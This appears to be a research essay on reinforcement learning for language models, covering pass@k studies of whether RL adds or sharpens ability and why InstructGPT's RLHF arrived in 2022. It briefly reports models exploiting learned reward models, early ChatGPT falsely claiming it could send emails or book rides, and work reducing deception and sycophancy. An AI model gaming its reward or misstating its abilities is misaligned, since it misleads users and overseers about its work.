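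The habits could also come from pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that showed them, had a larger Qwen model rewrite the pages as questions with worked answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. This closed the gap with Qwen, while training on the same amount of mathematics without the habits did little. Using a larger model was less reliable, since Llama-3.1-70B showed more of the habits overall than the 3B Llama but still rarely abandoned a failing approach. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar result from the OctoThinker project, in which extra training between pretraining and RL brought Llama models up to Qwen's level in mathematics.

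The Countdown experiment covers one game, and stronger models wrote or rewrote all the helpful text. Still, it is a clear case in which neither size nor starting accuracy predicted how much a model would gain. Llama seems to have lacked an approach to problems that RL could build on, and very little text was enough to supply it.

### Does RL add ability or sharpen what is there?

If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model limits what RL can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current RLVR works this way. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows one run on Qwen2.5-7B,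 tested on competition problems not used in training.

| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. An RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The base model's correct answers do not seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read its correct answers to the hardest AIME problems and found at least one valid line of reasoning for five of the six problems they could assess. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k they tested.

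The reweighting formula cannot explain a fall in pass@k. With a reward of 1 or 0, it multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β) on every problem, so pass@k should rise for every k. If pass@k falls, real training must have lowered the model's chance of solving some problems.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the fall to the order of training. When they ran RL after SFT on the same problems, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly. When they ran RL directly on the base model, both rose. They suggest that the model had already learned to solve the problems during SFT, so it had little left to discover during RL. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen models that Yue and colleagues used for mathematics had not been through a separate SFT stage. Bansal and colleagues also tested only up to 32 attempts, and some losses in other studies appear only with more attempts.

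The difficulty of the training problems is another possible explanation. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems so that they could control exactly what the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128. When they ran RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose by as much as 42% on harder problems, and it rose even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost always failed to solve.

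RL also depended on what the model had seen in pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues put the same arithmetic in a new setting, RL failed if that setting had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but worked if it had made up 1%. These are toy problems, but the results show that RL can extend the abilities of a model with an eighth as many parameters as the 2019 GPT-2.

The evidence for a fall in pass@k is weaker than it first appeared. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-examined nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues used. A crossover occurs when the trained model leads its base model with few attempts but trails it with many. Only one model passed a statistical test for a crossover, and it did so narrowly. None passed after a correction for testing multiple models. Limits on answer length also distort the comparison, because unfinished answers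 were counted as wrong. One base model hit a limit of about 8,000 tokens on 31% of its answers, while its RL-trained version did so on 12%.

Yang then used a longer limit and 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with the training data of one of the models tested. Two 1.5B models did show a crossover. One gained 7.6 percentage points with one attempt and lost 2.0 points with 128. Two 7B models showed no statistically supported loss.

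The losses came from a small group of problems. Before RL, one of the 1.5B models solved two particular AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. Afterwards, it solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. On average, RL improved the model's success on hard problems, but on 2–3% of the problems that the base model had sometimes solved, the trained model settled on a single wrong answer. Yang models this by adding a general sharpening to the reweighting formula:

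ln(q/(1−q)) = a ln(p/(1−p)) + h + 1/β

Here p and q are the success rates before and after RL. When a is 1, h is zero and the formula reduces to ordinary reweighting. When a is greater than 1, training also favors answers that were already likely, and h becomes strongly negative if most of the model's errors are the same wrong answer. As a result, the success rate can rise on one problem and fall on another that started at the same rate.

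Yang also ran RL on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested the resulting models with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four RL-trained versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, while a version trained with SFT stayed ahead throughout. The loss therefore occurs in some small models, but it is minor and affects few problems.

More recent papers still disagree about whether RL expands a model's abilities or sharpens the ones it already has. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that RL does not expand ability, because a 14B model's pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, though that would be a difference of only one problem on a 30-problem test. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also favors sharpening, because it found that RL changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that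 sharpening a base model's output directly, without RL, does not consistently reproduce the gain on AIME. Replacing a few of the base model's token choices gave a higher pass@256 than RL did, so much of the benefit may depend on a few tokens in each answer.

### What carries over to preference fine-tuning

Pretraining text probably affects RLHF too, because RLHF also reinforces what a model already produces. In the RLVR experiments, a modest amount of relevant text helped small models more than a large increase in size did. OpenAI changed its pretraining text between the 2019 and 2020 summarization studies. Given the RLVR results, that change is a more plausible source of the improvement than the increase from 774 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

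The sampling limit is less strict for RLHF, because labelers can rank a model's answers even when all of them are bad. It was also not the main obstacle for GPT-2, which, after supervised fine-tuning, already summarized Reddit posts accurately about a quarter of the time.

RLHF has a different limit, because models learn to exploit a learned reward. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model on checkable answers for 10,400 steps. When it later trained DeepSeek-R1 to be helpful and harmless, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model to exploit them. RLHF may therefore be unable to produce gains that need thousands of RL steps, even when the base model is capable of them.

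In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, direct RL left the 1B model's scores on six general tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. Anthropic's RLHF had lowered the scores of its small models (the alignment tax), but RL evidently does not have to do this to a 1B model. The training covered only mathematics, however, and a reward for pleasing conversation might change the model more broadly.

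A fall in pass@256 matters much less for an assistant than for a system that solves checkable problems. With a checker, a user can generate hundreds of answers and keep one that works. Someone who asks for a summary or a letter usually reads only the first answer, so RLHF mostly needs to make good answers more frequent.

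## What held RLHF back: computing power, ideas or data

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022. The smallest InstructGPT model started from a base model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-2, so it isn't obvious why that model came three years later.

RLHF may have paid off too little on weaker models to be worth pursuing. Researchers may have lacked the right methods and labels. Or they may have needed to see a strong model before they knew what to aim for and could justify the expense, even if a weaker model would have been enough to develop the method. Whether more researchers, or faster ones, could have produced InstructGPT sooner depends on which explanation is right.

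### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Work on human feedback for language models began before GPT-2, according to the history in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train game-playing agents and simulated robots. In mid-2017, he and Alec Radford, the researcher behind the first GPT model, built a language prototype with LSTMs, an older kind of network than the transformers in the GPT models. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up.

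Christiano had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018. That year another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, started a larger team, which had to build the infrastructure for working with large language models while colleagues were still developing GPT-2. OpenAI published the results on 19 September 2019. The work had taken about 2.5 times as long as Christiano expected.

| Date | Event |
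|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 |
| September 2019 | OpenAI publishes RLHF experiments on the 774M GPT-2 |
| January 2020 | OpenAI researchers publish scaling laws, which predict how a model's error falls with size, data and compute |
| June 2020 | OpenAI opens GPT-3 to customers from a waitlist |
| September 2020 | OpenAI publishes RLHF summarizers with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
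| Early 2021 | The first InstructGPT model, trained only on demonstrations, enters beta |
| March 2022 | OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper, with RLHF |

The summarization study came out only three months after customers got access to GPT-3, so the researchers must have started it well before then. They were improving RLHF on smaller models while GPT-3 was still in development.

Most of InstructGPT's other ingredients did not depend on GPT-3 either.

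| Ingredient | First available | Did it depend on GPT-3? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2017 | No |
| Reward model trained on human comparisons | 2017, for games and simulated robots | No |
| KL penalty | 2017, for generating melodies and molecules | No |
| Base model with the compute of the smallest InstructGPT | 2019 | No |
| Closely supervised labelers | 2020 | No |
| 6B reward model | 2020 | No, since a model of that size takes 3% of GPT-3's compute |
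| Prompts and answers written by labelers | By early 2021 | Partly |
| Instructions from customers | 2021 | Yes, in practice |

A "no" here means only that OpenAI could have had the ingredient without GPT-3. It might not have thought of looking for it.

### Where the prompts came from

RLHF needs prompts as well as judgments, and a general assistant needs a wide variety of them. OpenAI had no ready supply because customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to write the first ones. Some were arbitrary tasks that only had to be varied. Others combined an instruction with several example questions and answers. Labelers also wrote prompts for uses that people had described when applying to the waitlist for OpenAI's API, the service that gives customers access to its models. To keep the applications anonymous, a separate labeler first turned them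 into vague, general tasks.

The 11,295 labeler-written prompts in the supervised stage came from a smaller number of distinct instructions, because the researchers turned each instruction with K examples into K training prompts. Each prompt used one example as the question and the others as context.

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on this material and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers who tried it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with models, saw a notice that OpenAI might train on their prompts. Customers later supplied most of the prompts for the reward model and all of the prompts for RL. The RL prompts came from about 5,200 customers, averaging six prompts each.

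In 2019, OpenAI could have paid labelers to invent tasks for GPT-2, but it had no product and therefore no waitlist to consult. Labelers' prompts also did not closely resemble customers' prompts. In the demonstration data, labelers' prompts averaged 437 tokens and customers' 153, partly because labelers included so many examples.

The choice of tasks seems to matter more than the number of examples. The versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the public FLAN and T0 collections learned from about a million examples each. The SFT model learned from fewer than 13,000 demonstrations, yet it won at least 70% of comparisons against each of them on customers' prompts. Some of that advantage may reflect the style of the demonstrations, since OpenAI's own labelers wrote them. But researchers guessing at useful tasks in 2019 would probably have chosen ones like those in the public collections.

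Nobody trained InstructGPT's RL stage on labelers' prompts alone, so it's unclear how much the customers' prompts added.

### The cost of RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues report training compute for the 175B model in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
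| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RL, including the pretraining updates | 60 | 1.6% |

RLHF took little computing power by the standards of a company that already had GPT-3, but a lot by the standards of 2019. The 60 petaflop/s-days for RL come to 5.2 × 10^21 operations, about two and a half times the best estimate for pretraining the largest GPT-2.

RL on a small model takes far less compute. InstructGPT's policy, reward model and value function had 187 billion parameters in total in the largest version and 13 billion in the smallest. If the compute used for RL is proportional to that total, the smallest version needed about 4 petaflop/s-days, which is roughly a sixth of what its base model took to pretrain and an amount OpenAI could have supplied in 2019.

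Human labeling didn't have to take years either. If ranking the answers to one prompt takes 15 minutes, 40 full-time contractors could get through the reward model's 33,207 training prompts in about five weeks. Training the contractors and deciding what to ask them would take more time, and the 2019 study had shown how badly those steps could go wrong.

### What the researchers said

The most direct support for the view that RLHF had to wait for larger models comes from Dario Amodei, who helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 before co-founding Anthropic. In a co-founders' conversation that Anthropic released in December 2024, he said the whole reason for scaling up was that "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of."

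Whether a model is capable enough depends on the goal. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model that people could interact with and give feedback on, and that was strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences." That is far harder than writing a cheerful sentence, which GPT-2 learned to do from 5,000 comparisons.

Amodei's remark may be as much about the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 as about the move to GPT-3. According to Hao, Amodei turned to language models to use human feedback outside toy environments, found GPT-1 too limited, and worked with Radford on what became GPT-2.

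RLHF was only one of the reasons for scaling. In the same conversation, another co-founder added that the safety team had worked on scaling to forecast AI trends and get people to take safety seriously. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* says that the scaling laws its founders developed in 2019 helped justify training GPT-3. Amodei's comment is good evidence that some of GPT-3's builders wanted it for RLHF, but weaker evidence that RLHF needed it.

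John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, invented PPO, the RL algorithm used in InstructGPT, and led the creation of ChatGPT. In May 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that after GPT-2 he was still not fully convinced that language models would revolutionize everything. He moved his own work and his team's to language models only after GPT-3. He thus spent more than a year after GPT-2 mainly on other things, although PPO already worked on language models.

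Schulman went further in a December 2025 interview with the software company Cursor. According to a summary, TeamDay's *John Schulman*, he said that in 2018 or 2019 a few people with full hindsight could have built a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. As support, he pointed out that one person wrote nanoGPT, a compact program for training GPT-style models, and that it runs on a single machine.

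This claim covers pretraining as well as RLHF. With "full hindsight", the small team would already know which architecture to scale, what text to collect, how to divide compute between parameters and data, and what kind of assistant to build. Much of the missing knowledge came from experiments that used a lot of compute, so TeamDay goes too far in concluding that the barrier was knowledge and conviction rather than compute.

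The largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. GPT-3 used around 160 times as much compute, which would have cost about $7 million at the same price per operation. The nanochat project later matched GPT-2 with perhaps an eighteenth of its compute. If hindsight saved as much at GPT-3's scale, training would have cost around $400,000. That estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten, because GPT-2's compute is uncertain and the saving might be different for a larger model. Nanochat also benefits from web text that developers filtered with the help of later language models. Still, Schulman's claim is not absurd for a small team with a generous backer.

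Christiano recalls that before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training with expensive human evaluations was impractical. Early experiments helped change that view, and he says the 2020 summarization work made the method look ready for production. This suggests that ideas and engineering were holding RLHF back. But he also says that much of the follow-up work to RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 and started to work only on later models, which suggests that model capability limited that work.

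Some of that follow-up work used AI systems to help people judge difficult answers, by having models debate each other or by breaking a task into smaller ones. Christiano had expected this to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, a version of GPT-3 with about 7 billion parameters by outside estimates. He says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude, so debate and task decomposition did need scale, and much more of it than he had predicted.

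Christiano also doubts that RLHF mattered much commercially at the time. In early 2023 he wrote that imitation learning worked nearly as well. Critics replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano answered that the base model had improved, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for conversation, and that the public could easily try it. Schulman's account supports him on the base model, since ChatGPT started from GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022.

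Schulman's view of imitation lies between the two. He told Patel that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close to ChatGPT by supervised fine-tuning, but that a single round of human-written answers would not have been enough. People would have had to correct the model's own outputs over several rounds, which begins to resemble RL. A model has trouble fitting even excellent human answers if it could not have written them itself.

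### Did scale limit the payoff?

Experiments mostly contradict the idea that RLHF paid off only on large models. If that were true, the 2022 recipe should fail on a model like GPT-2, and better labels should make little difference. But with less than 1% of GPT-3's compute, a 1.3B model learned to write summaries that people preferred to human-written ones, and Anthropic found similar preference gains from RLHF across a wide range of model sizes.

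The explanation is more convincing if payoff means a product people can rely on. The 1.3B InstructGPT model wrote answers that labelers liked, but it almost always failed a simple editing task. A similar assistant in 2019 might have impressed researchers without attracting many customers, and OpenAI would then have lacked customer prompts to train on.

More researchers would have helped little with this problem unless they made pretraining cheaper. Suppose researchers had worked ten times as fast from February 2019, with the same supply of computers. If hardware determined when GPT-3 was released, the 16 months until its release in June 2020 would have stayed the same, and the next 21 months would have shrunk to about two. The InstructGPT paper would then have appeared after 18 months instead of 37.

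### Did ideas and labels limit progress?

If methods and labels were the bottleneck, improving them should produce large gains without a larger model, and there are many examples of this. Between 2019 and 2020, OpenAI trained its labelers properly, gave the value function its own network and started RL from a supervised summarizer. Later researchers improved the results further by changing only the algorithm.

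Schulman gives the more recent example of GPT-4. By May 2024, its Elo rating was about 100 points higher than at its release, equivalent to a 64% win rate against the original version. He attributes most of the gain to better post-training, including more and better data and repeated rounds of deployment and data collection.

Another of his examples, the switch to chat, needed almost no compute. OpenAI's earlier instruction-following models were supposed to complete a text in a helpful way, and this vague task confused both the models and the people labeling the data. Labelers found chat easier because they had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave. Using chat didn't require GPT-3, and Google was already building chatbots in 2020.

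A survey by Davidson and colleagues suggests that such gains are common. Most of the techniques they studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But most of those estimates come from models that were already fairly capable, so they don't show that every technique would have worked on GPT-2.

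If this explanation is right, more or faster researchers could have saved a lot of time. Working ten times as fast, they would have done 37 months of research in about four, plus the time labelers need. But speed alone would not have been enough, because a faster team that relied on the 2019 labelers' win rates would only have built models that were better at copying.

### Did scale limit discovery?

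People may also have needed GPT-3 to see what was worth building. If so, the ingredients should have existed for some time before anyone combined them, people and money should have moved into the field after a demonstration, and small models should have caught up once the goal was clear.

That matches much of the history. Schulman changed direction after GPT-3. Hao reports that Irving circulated a memo at DeepMind arguing for larger language models soon after moving there in October 2019, and that GPT-3 led the company to put more resources into them. OpenAI learned from the waitlist what people wanted to do with a language model, and got thousands of examples from the InstructGPT beta. Later, researchers used ChatGPT's answers to teach GPT-2 to follow simple instructions.

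However, scaling laws fitted to smaller models helped OpenAI justify the large risk of paying for GPT-3 before it was built, even though they predicted only how well a larger model would predict text. A comparable study of RLHF at several small sizes might have made the case for a general assistant before GPT-3. Anthropic ran such a study in 2022 and found that RLHF's effect on people's preferences was fairly predictable from small models.

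Adding researchers would have shortened this kind of delay only if some had pursued goals that others thought unpromising. A larger team with the same beliefs might have spent its time on games and robotics, which were also OpenAI priorities then. Faster researchers could have tried more goals, but they would still have had to recognize a promising result in GPT-2's unreliable output.

The discovery explanation is hard to separate from the one about ideas, since both imply that researchers could have developed the method on a small model, but they differ on why the ideas came late. GPT-3 had no obvious role in the labeling improvements of 2020, because the researchers were responding to a failure on GPT-2. The step from summarization to a general assistant fits the discovery explanation better, because OpenAI took its use cases from people who wanted access to GPT-3 and its later prompts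 from people using InstructGPT.

The discovery explanation also overlaps with the one about payoff. GPT-3 attracted customers because it was useful, and it was useful partly because it was large. Scale therefore probably sped up InstructGPT's development by bringing in users and money, even though RLHF could improve much smaller models.

### When small models can stand in for large ones

A researcher in 2019 could only have tested these ideas on small models, and whether such tests are informative depends on the method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the compute saved by many innovations in training language models changed little with scale. The main exception was the move from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grew with compute. Someone who compared the two only on small models would have underrated transformers, one of the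 most important advances in the field.

This may help explain why Christiano and Radford's 2017 prototype was disappointing. It used LSTMs, so its failure was weak evidence about whether human feedback would work on a transformer the size of GPT-2.

Failures on small models are especially hard to interpret. Schulman told Patel that learning in one domain may carry over to another in a larger model even if it doesn't in a GPT-2-sized one, because small models have to rely more on memorization. He was talking about pretraining, but the debate and decomposition experiments show a similar problem in alignment research. A failure can also come from the training recipe. Two of four RLHF runs on a 1B Pythia model produced nonsense, but a later algorithm worked well at that size.

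Successes with small models are more informative, since they show that a method can work without a large one. But the benefit may be smaller at scale, as it was in some experiments, and a fix for a problem that only small models have may be useless in large ones. Bai and colleagues warned about this after finding that RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of small models but raised those of large ones.

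A stronger model can also need much less data. According to Schulman, early versions of ChatGPT claimed they could send emails or book rides, and about 30 training examples of the model explaining its limits largely fixed this, even for abilities the examples did not mention. He thinks a weaker model can learn almost any behavior with enough data, but that each skill may take a lot of effort. Researchers experimenting on a small model might therefore identify the right training data and still greatly overestimate how much of it a large model needs.

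Small models are most useful when they already show the behavior being studied and researchers can measure improvement reliably. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. This kind of work favors fast researchers because the failures are already well defined and each experiment is cheap. The summarization work of 2019 had no reliable measure of improvement, and the general assistant of 2022 was not clearly defined until people began using one.

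Running the same experiment at several sizes makes small-model results easier to interpret. If the gain is steady or changes smoothly, researchers have some basis for predicting the result at the next size up. But if a method fails at every size they can run, as debate and decomposition did for Christiano, they can't tell whether it needs a somewhat larger model, a hundred times more compute or a different approach.
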